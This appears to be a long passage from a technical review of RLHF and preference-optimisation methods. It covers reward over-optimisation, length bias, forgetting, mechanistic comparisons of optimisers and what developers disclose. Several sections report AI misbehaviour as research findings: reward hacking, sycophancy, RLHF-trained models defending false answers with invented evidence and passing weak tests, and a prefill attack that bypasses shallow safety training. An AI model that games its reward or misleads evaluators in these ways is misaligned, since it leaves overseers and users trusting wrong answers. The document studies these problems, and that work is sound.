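The table covers only one model and one optimiser, and the chat benchmarks use AI judges, so these results aren't enough to show that the reward model always matters more than the optimiser. They do show why comparisons that use a single reward model and a single set of prompts can disagree. GRPO would have looked almost useless for chat if ArmoRM had been the only reward model, and excellent if the second Skywork model had been. But with that Skywork model, the trained model's knowledge score also fell by 13 points, which anyone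 who measured only chat would have missed.

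## Experiments on how strongly the reward is pursued

Most comparisons of optimisers test each method at a single optimisation strength. Other experiments keep the optimiser fixed and vary the strength by changing β, the number of training steps, or the number of responses N in best-of-N. They show that when optimisation is strong enough, the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall. This is called *over-optimisation*.

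### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring over-optimisation with people would be very expensive, because it takes reliable ratings at many points in many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulation instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one, and trained *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

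Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, best-of-16 gains 0.99 points of gold reward. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses and falls to 1.16 with 60,000.

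The formulas peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If they still hold at larger KL divergences, the gain falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-N and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

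Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as they grew. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

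### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without improving anything. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while raising the divergence only slightly.

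Reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but later reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-N.

Optimisers are hard to compare fairly because even two runs that end at the same KL divergence can differ in how strongly they pursue the reward. A better experiment would trace the whole curve of reward against KL divergence for each optimiser, then compare their behaviour at equal proxy reward or at the best point on each curve. Few published comparisons of PPO and DPO do this.

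### What the KL penalty changed

Developers add the KL penalty to keep the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by running PPO with several values of its coefficient β. They found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. A run with a penalty settled at some distance from the starting point, and a run without one had the same gold reward when it passed that distance.

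At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty achieved a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no higher gold reward, so the proxy overestimated their quality by more. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be sensitive to other training settings. In their remaining experiments, they set the penalty coefficient β to zero and relied on PPO's clip to slow the policy's drift.

If the result holds more widely, a larger penalty coefficient β protects an assistant only by limiting how much it changes. The penalty would not steer training towards changes that people would like rather than those that exploit the reward model.

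### Why quality falls

Noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall on its own. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gain in true reward is a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

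If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The real improvement therefore grows with the apparent one, so this kind of noise would make the proxy overestimate the improvement but would never make the responses worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are consistently better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is always good. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, including many that no longer benefit from the extra length. The team had seen this problem in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

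### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also suffers from overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss ignores a pair once the margin between its two responses is large enough. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

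As β decreased and the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. The same happened within single runs. When β was low, the model often performed best after a quarter of the data, and further training made it worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

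Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms that the win rate rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but it can't establish which curve DPO follows.

The cause is probably the coverage problem, in which DPO's loss barely constrains the probability of responses outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference pair, and all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

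Neither the loss nor the accuracy with which a DPO model ranked pairs of responses was closely related to its win rate. A developer who watches only these ordinary training statistics could miss the decline and train well past the best point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, interprets such results as a sign that over-optimisation is a general problem of preference-based training, so replacing PPO with DPO would not remove it.

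### A larger judge and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the one from InstructGPT, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion.

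They began with a simplified theory in which every possible response has its own independent, normally distributed reward. With $M$ comparisons, at most $2M$ responses appear in the data, and the policy can know nothing about the rest. The gain from optimisation is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot help. The useful KL divergence therefore grows very slowly with the data, and one more unit of it requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

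To test the theory, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and one that rose in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. The peak still grew slowly when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

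These results are stronger evidence for the slow growth than for the explanation of it. The theory largely ignores the fact that real reward models can generalise from one response to similar ones. The experiment also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, from 2 prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

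Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and also reweighted sampled responses using the formula for the best policy. The two methods gave similar results. This updates the evidence on over-optimisation for large judges, but because they did not train a policy, it doesn't show how PPO or GRPO would behave in a model of current size.

### Length as a source of reward

Average reward curves don't show how the answers change. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined answer length, which had often increased in earlier experiments. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between replies in a dialogue (RLCD).

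To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group. If training had improved the content, responses of the same length should have scored higher afterwards. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close the response came to a target length. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the resulting responses with the SFT model's.

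| Dataset | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. On Stack, the gain depended less on length, perhaps because the answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO.

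The win rates for the length-only reward suggest that the learned reward models had contributed little that the judges valued beyond length. The judges' preference for long answers only partly explains these win rates. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. PPO with the length-only reward had a higher win rate, although its answers were shorter, averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

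Tripling β reduced the average length on WebGPT from 230 to 120 tokens, but the resulting model won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the larger β did not shorten the answers. Other changes to PPO also reduced length on some datasets, but none worked on all three.

The team traced the problem mainly to the reward models. In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model had learned little from most pairs, and in the pairs on which it was most confident, the longer answer tended to be the preferred one. Training with PPO then made answers more than twice as long. When the team balanced the lengths in the Stack data, PPO's answers became shorter than the SFT model's and won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. Balancing the WebGPT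 data in the same way produced a reward model barely better than chance.

The reward can therefore make responses longer independently of any bias in the optimiser, such as GRPO's division by response length. Rafailov and colleagues found that, in DPO, smaller models and models kept closer to the reference model by a higher β relied more on length to separate good responses from bad ones. Correcting DPO's loss for length changed the results at each KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

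### Diversity and generalisation

Strong optimisation also narrows the range of answers, even when the reward is accurate. Suppose a user asks for a story idea, and the reference model gives each of four ideas a 25% probability. Their rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. At β = 1, the best policy gives the top idea 29% of the time. At β = 0.05, it gives that idea 86% of the time, although the other three are nearly as good.

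In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that models generalised better to new kinds of input after RLHF than after SFT, especially to inputs least like the training data, but produced much less varied responses. An assistant trained with RLHF may therefore handle an unusual request better but offer many people the same plot for a story. *RLHF Deciphered*, a review from 2024, adds that a model may lose calibration after RLHF, so that its probabilities no longer match how often it is right.

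Theory offers some support for the result on generalisation. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the generalisation error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and data that cover the relevant features well, and it does not show that RLHF should generalise better than SFT.

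Newer methods are meant to restore some of the lost variety. Song describes one that keeps rare but good responses when building preference pairs, and another that adds novelty and surprise to the reward. Both change the reward or the responses used in training, so a developer could combine them with different optimisers.

### What a simulated judge cannot show

The over-optimisation curves measure the gap between one reward model and another. The gap between a reward model and human preferences could be larger, or its curve could have a different shape. Gao and colleagues note that their gold and proxy models may share errors, which would not show up in the simulation.

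One of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored this at 0.55, above the sponge, though most people would surely rank the sponge higher.

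The experiments on DPO and on length used AI judges based on general language models. Besides favouring long responses, such judges tend to prefer responses from their own model family and whichever response comes first, according to Song. Swapping the order of the responses and using judges from different families can reduce these biases. But agreement among AI judges cannot show whether a person would notice a false claim, feel flattered, or trust an answer too much.

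To look for sycophancy in human preference data, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a language model to describe how the two responses in each pair differed, then tested which differences predicted the labellers' choices. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors. In a separate test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

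Sharma and colleagues also optimised responses against the reward model for Claude 2, an assistant from Anthropic. This sometimes made responses less truthful and more sycophantic, but the effect varied between kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed too. These mixed results fit the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues, under which optimisation increases agreement only where responses that agree with the user tend to receive higher rewards.

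In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting a model's errors. Human evaluators had limited time to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models' answers convinced the evaluators more often but were not correct more often, so the evaluators approved more wrong answers. Some answers defended a false conclusion with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

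A simulation that treats a gold model's score as the truth would record this change as an improvement if the gold model was as easy to mislead as the evaluators. The time limit probably made the effect larger than it would be for experts with a whole day to check, but users of a chat assistant often have little time and ask about subjects they don't know well.

### Remedies

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but a developer needs regular judgements from a separate source to know when to stop, because the proxy reward keeps rising after quality has peaked and DPO's loss is no better as a guide. Gao and colleagues' result on policy size suggests that the peak may come at a similar KL divergence for small and large policies, in which case a developer could save effort by finding it on a small one. They tested only two sizes, though, and a developer would have to find the peak again for each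 reward model and optimiser.

Another approach makes the reward harder to exploit. In an ensemble, several reward models score each response, and training gives less reward when they disagree. Ensembles reduce over-optimisation but cannot eliminate it, because all the models may make the same mistake. If they all learned from data in which longer answers usually won, they will all give a bad long answer too high a score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists several related techniques, including estimates of the reward model's uncertainty. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one, and ODIN separates the part of the reward that depends on length so that training can leave it out.

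Rubric-based rewards replace an overall score with a list of criteria for each prompt, such as whether an answer mentions a drug's main side effect. An AI judge checks each criterion. This should make it harder to earn reward through length or tone alone, but a policy can still learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If $k$ rounds of retraining divide the distance $d$ equally, and the constants stay the same in each round, the final gold reward rises by

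$$b\,d\,\log k$$

Going from one round to two adds about $0.69\,b\,d$, and it takes two more rounds to add the same amount again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar pattern in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where retraining slowed over-optimisation but each new round helped less.

Retraining and ensembles make the reward model's scores match its labellers' judgements more closely. They do little to reduce the errors that Wen and colleagues found, because labellers who approve a convincing wrong answer will approve it again in the next round. Reducing those errors requires labellers to judge answers more accurately, and more time, reliable sources or a program that checks answers can help them do so.

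## What different optimisers change inside the model

Two chat models can get the same benchmark score and still arrive at their answers differently. Researchers have therefore examined the weights of models trained with different optimisers, which training adjusts, and their *activations*, the numbers a model computes from its weights as it processes a text. They also compare output probabilities token by token, which can reveal changes that don't show up in a score for the whole answer.

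### Probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A language model processes each token in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers for that token, called activations. A *linear probe* is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether it is rude. The researcher fits the probe on labelled examples and tests it on others. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

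Unlike a probe, which can find only what the researcher has labelled, a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of patterns, or *features*, using only a few for each token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language or an apology.

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for two models, here the same model before and after training. Each feature has a vector in each model's activation space. If the vector is close to zero in one model, the feature belongs only to the other. If both models have the feature, the researcher can check whether training strengthened, weakened or rotated it.

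### Six optimisers compared

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used all three tools to compare PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. They took three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that could already follow instructions and trained each on versions of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. To save computation, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

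The team ran 10,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses through each model and tested whether a probe could identify the chosen response from the activations. This measures how clearly a model's activations separate better from worse existing text, not how well the model writes. They also ran MT-Bench, a set of chat questions on which an AI judge marks each answer out of 10. The table shows probe accuracy at each model's best layer, followed by the average MT-Bench score.

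| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6%, 4.84 | 84.4%, 6.33 | 89.0%, 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2%, 4.70 | 95.8%, 6.31 | 97.0%, 7.28 |
| GRPO | 81.8%, 4.69 | 94.6%, 6.36 | 94.8%, 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6%, 4.94 | 84.7%, 6.23 | 89.0%, 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6%, 4.59 | 84.6%, 6.62 | 89.1%, 7.33 |
| DPO | 76.7%, 4.70 | 80.3%, 6.45 | 84.7%, 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9%, 4.70 | 78.6%, 2.12 | 85.4%, 5.41 |

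KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models, while PPO and SimPO left them almost unchanged. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. In the crosscoder results, all six methods kept most of the starting model's features, but DPO rotated many of the shared ones and ORPO weakened them. This suggests that DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in different ways.

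Every MT-Bench average except ORPO's is within 0.3 points of the starting model's. The judge marked only 80 turns per model, so differences this small could easily be noise. ORPO's collapse on Llama is far too large to be noise, but ORPO ran at ten times the learning rate of DPO, SimPO and KTO, so the collapse may reflect poor settings more than ORPO's loss function. The ORPO model that Janiak and colleagues trained did not break down like this.

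Other choices in the study make it hard to attribute the internal differences to the optimisers. Sinha and colleagues used a KL penalty for PPO but none for GRPO, and did not match how far each method moved the model. For each method, they took the probe's response pairs from the corresponding version of UltraFeedback. KTO's version labels single responses as good or bad, so its probe may have had an easier test. PPO and GRPO shared a version, but only GRPO's probe accuracy rose, so the data alone can't explain GRPO's result.

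The team attributes KTO's high accuracy to a heavier penalty on undesirable responses, but in their runs they weighted desirable and undesirable responses equally.

The crosscoder results are weaker still. About 95% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active. The team also examined each method around the layer where its probe worked best, which for Llama meant layers 12 to 14 for DPO and 23 to 25 for KTO. Any difference between these two methods could therefore be due to the layers examined.

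*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) also reports a contrast between DPO and methods that learn from fresh samples. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning for mathematics made internal connections more active and their activity more varied, while DPO's effects were weaker or inconsistent. PPO also learns from fresh samples, but it barely changed the probe results in Sinha and colleagues' study, so fresh samples don't seem to guarantee a visible internal change.

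### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Probes show only correlation. To test whether an internal change causes a change in behaviour, researchers alter the activations directly and see what the model then writes.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO in this way on GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters. Training it on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations reduced its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Before this training, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity; afterwards it wrote "work" and then praised the person.

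DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues had identified 128 vectors in the network that make toxic words more likely, and these were almost unchanged after training. Small changes throughout the network together kept the vectors from becoming as active as before. The researchers could reactivate the vectors and make the model toxic again. They concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it, which would help explain why users can undo safety training so easily.

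Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account incomplete. They ran the original model with selected neurons set to their average activations in the DPO-trained model, a technique known as activation patching. If those neurons were responsible for DPO's effect, patching them should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

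The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the network. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it. When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons that had moved away, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's reduction in every model. The capability to produce toxic text may well survive training, as Lee and colleagues argued, but DPO does not suppress it mainly through a few toxic neurons. Both teams studied only DPO, so their results don't show whether PPO or GRPO would reduce toxicity in the same way.

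### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed after PPO, GRPO, DPO, ORPO, KTO, SimPO or a related method. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. When they repeated DPO training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

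How many weights changed depended more on the training text than on the optimiser. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore believe that updates are sparse when the training text is close to what the model would write anyway. Their ORPO model fits this explanation less well, because 77% of its weights stayed the same even though it started from a pretrained model with no SFT and learned from a fixed dataset.

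Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears when the computer rounds the result. For a weight of 0.5, an update of 0.001 has no visible effect. Reinforcement learning generally uses small learning rates, so most of its updates fall below the threshold. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a more precise format and got models that performed equally well with no sparsity.

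*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues more narrowly that rounding exaggerates the pattern, but that reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, also tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to the main directions of the pretrained matrices. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) again finds sparse updates regardless of the reinforcement learning algorithm, though they become less sparse as training continues.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that, of the weights DPO changed, 59% also changed under another algorithm trained on different data, compared with 23% expected by chance. This might mean that the two algorithms modify the same part of the model. But rounding could produce some of the overlap, because in any run a small update is less likely to be rounded away when the weight is small.

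### Forgetting

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of what a model has lost. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss directly by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare the best trade-offs between new and old skills. GRPO improved the new skill and barely changed the old ones. SFT also improved the new skill but weakened the old ones, most sharply when the model was trained on mathematics.

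The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment where the team could run training to completion. In that same experiment, measures of change in the weights explained 34 to 58%, and measures of change in the activations explained 52 to 55%. Sparse updates, the explanation Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested, are therefore unlikely to be the reason that reinforcement learning forgets less.

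A simple example shows why learning from a model's own responses keeps the divergence low. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a short style 30% of the time, correctly in a long style 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. If the reward depends only on correctness, the nearest policy that is always right keeps the two styles in the same ratio, at 75% and 25%. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.92. SFT on demonstrations written only in the long style pushes that style towards 100%, where the divergence is 2.30. Both policies are always right, but the second also changes the model's style for no benefit. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple classifier that fitting such stylistic preferences can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct.

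Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether GRPO causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses or because it also learns from incorrect ones. A version of REINFORCE trained only on the model's correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, trained on good and bad answers that the model had not written, behaved like SFT. SFT on the outputs of a GRPO-trained model caused no more forgetting than GRPO. These results suggest that the optimiser affects forgetting mainly through the responses it trains the model on.

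Later work supports the comparison. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found more forgetting after SFT than after reinforcement learning across several datasets, model families and sizes. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but SFT then never reached the same performance on the new task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning caused almost no loss of instruction-following in a family of reasoning models.

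InstructGPT fits this account less well, because its benchmark scores still dropped with a much larger β, which should have kept the KL divergence small. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers to well-defined tasks, so their result may not fully apply to an assistant trained on a learned reward for open-ended chat.

### How far into a response safety training reaches

An average over a whole response can hide where in the response a model has changed. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared Gemma and Llama-2 models with their safety-trained versions and found that training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Safety training makes a model much more likely to begin its reply to a dangerous request with words such as "I can't help". Even the original model would usually go on to refuse after such an opening,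 so training changes the later tokens little.

This leaves the model vulnerable to an attacker who can write the first words of its reply, for instance "Sure, here are the steps". The reply is then already past the point where training had the most effect, and the model may simply continue it.

The cause seems to be common to all the optimisers. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their gradients on early tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same tendency without assuming a particular training objective. When any of these methods raises a token's log-probability, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability. This factor is 0.98 for a refusal's opening word if that word has a probability of 2%, but only 0.01 for each later word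 if those are 99% likely once the refusal has begun.

Developers can make the change reach further into the response without replacing the optimiser. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. It was also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of the reply. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train models to reason about safety, and reports a change that lasts through the whole response to harmful requests but is small for ordinary requests.

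*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead accepts that the change will be concentrated in a few places. It trains the model to assess the request before deciding how to respond, so that the largest change comes around that decision rather than in the first words of a refusal.

### Links between internal changes and behaviour

A model with clearer internal preferences, as measured by probe accuracy, is not necessarily a better assistant. Among the Qwen models of Sinha and colleagues, KTO had the highest probe accuracy but the second-lowest MT-Bench score, above only ORPO. DPO had the lowest probe accuracy and the highest MT-Bench score. The MT-Bench scores of KTO and DPO differ by only 0.11 points, which is too little to conclude that unclear preferences are better. The Llama models are more informative because their probe accuracy was similar after DPO (80.3%) and ORPO (78.6%), yet the DPO model worked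 normally and the ORPO model was close to useless.

Evidence on harmful requests also shows that information a probe can read from a model's activations does not necessarily affect what the model does. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that, as a model continues writing a harmful response, a probe can detect the harmfulness more and more clearly if the researcher inserts the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn.

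Changes in how readable a model's preferences are may matter more to auditors than to users. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model could behave well while its preferences become harder to read with probes. They cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards weakened probes meant to detect deception, even where behaviour seemed to improve.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is better supported, because Shenfeld and colleagues changed the training responses and saw forgetting change as predicted. But it concerns the source of the responses more than the loss. There is no comparable evidence here that the internal differences among PPO, GRPO, DPO and KTO affect flattery, refusals or accuracy. According to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), studies of optimisation usually report benchmark scores without internal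 causes, and studies of internal mechanisms rarely compare training objectives. Yang and colleagues' patching method could help close this gap. Researchers could train PPO and DPO models on the same toxicity data until they were equally polite, then test whether the same neurons were responsible and whether one model was easier to make toxic again.

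## What developers disclose about the training of deployed assistants

Nearly all the experiments so far used small open models that researchers trained for the purpose. To apply the results to a deployed assistant, we need to know which optimiser and rewards its developer chose. Developers who release a model's weights usually publish these details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published much less about the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

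### Meta's move from PPO to DPO

After InstructGPT, Meta gave one of the most detailed early accounts. For Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, it collected more than a million human comparisons and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then built five successive versions of the assistant. It trained the first four using only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on answers chosen by best-of-N, and added PPO for the fifth.

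A year later, Meta dropped PPO and trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta did not publish the comparison, so we can't tell how well it had tuned PPO.

Meta's version of DPO also differed from the plain offline method in three ways that the label "DPO" doesn't cover, each of which could affect how the assistant behaves. Most of the pairs in each round came from the best models of the previous round, so they stayed close to what the policy would write. Meta added an SFT term for the chosen answer, which counteracts likelihood displacement. It also left formatting tokens out of the loss, because they appear in both answers of a pair, and raising and lowering their probability at once had made the model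 repeat itself or stop abruptly.

### Which optimisers developers name

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. It trained Tülu 3 (November 2024) with DPO on pairs of responses compared by an AI judge, then with PPO on verifiable rewards. It trained Olmo 3 (November 2025) in the same order, but with a variant of GRPO instead of PPO. Ai2 also tried PPO instead of DPO in the preference stage of Tülu 3. PPO scored about as well without much tuning, but used far more compute.

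Several Chinese developers have used GRPO or a related method. Alibaba used GRPO for the reasoning stage of Qwen3 (May 2025), then ran a general stage with rewards from rules, AI judges and a reward model trained on human preferences. Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B (May 2025) with a modified GRPO and automatic checks of mathematics and code. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe GRPO followed by distillation. Moonshot AI used its own objective for Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025).

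JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, used a GRPO variant for its model Mellum 2. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team used only automatic checks because every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous test of correctness. The team therefore did not need a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the updates.

OpenAI withheld the training method from its 2023 GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. Its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't name the optimiser. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in chosen character traits. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) mentions verifiable rewards, rewards from AI judges and changes to the reinforcement learning algorithm, but doesn't name the algorithm.

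| Model | Date | Optimiser named | Sources of reward or preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | rejection sampling, then PPO | reward models trained on human comparisons |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | DPO | human comparisons |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO, then PPO | AI-judged comparisons, automatic checks |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | GRPO (reasoning stage) | automatic checks, AI judges, learned reward model |
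| MiMo-7B | May 2025 | modified GRPO | automatic checks |
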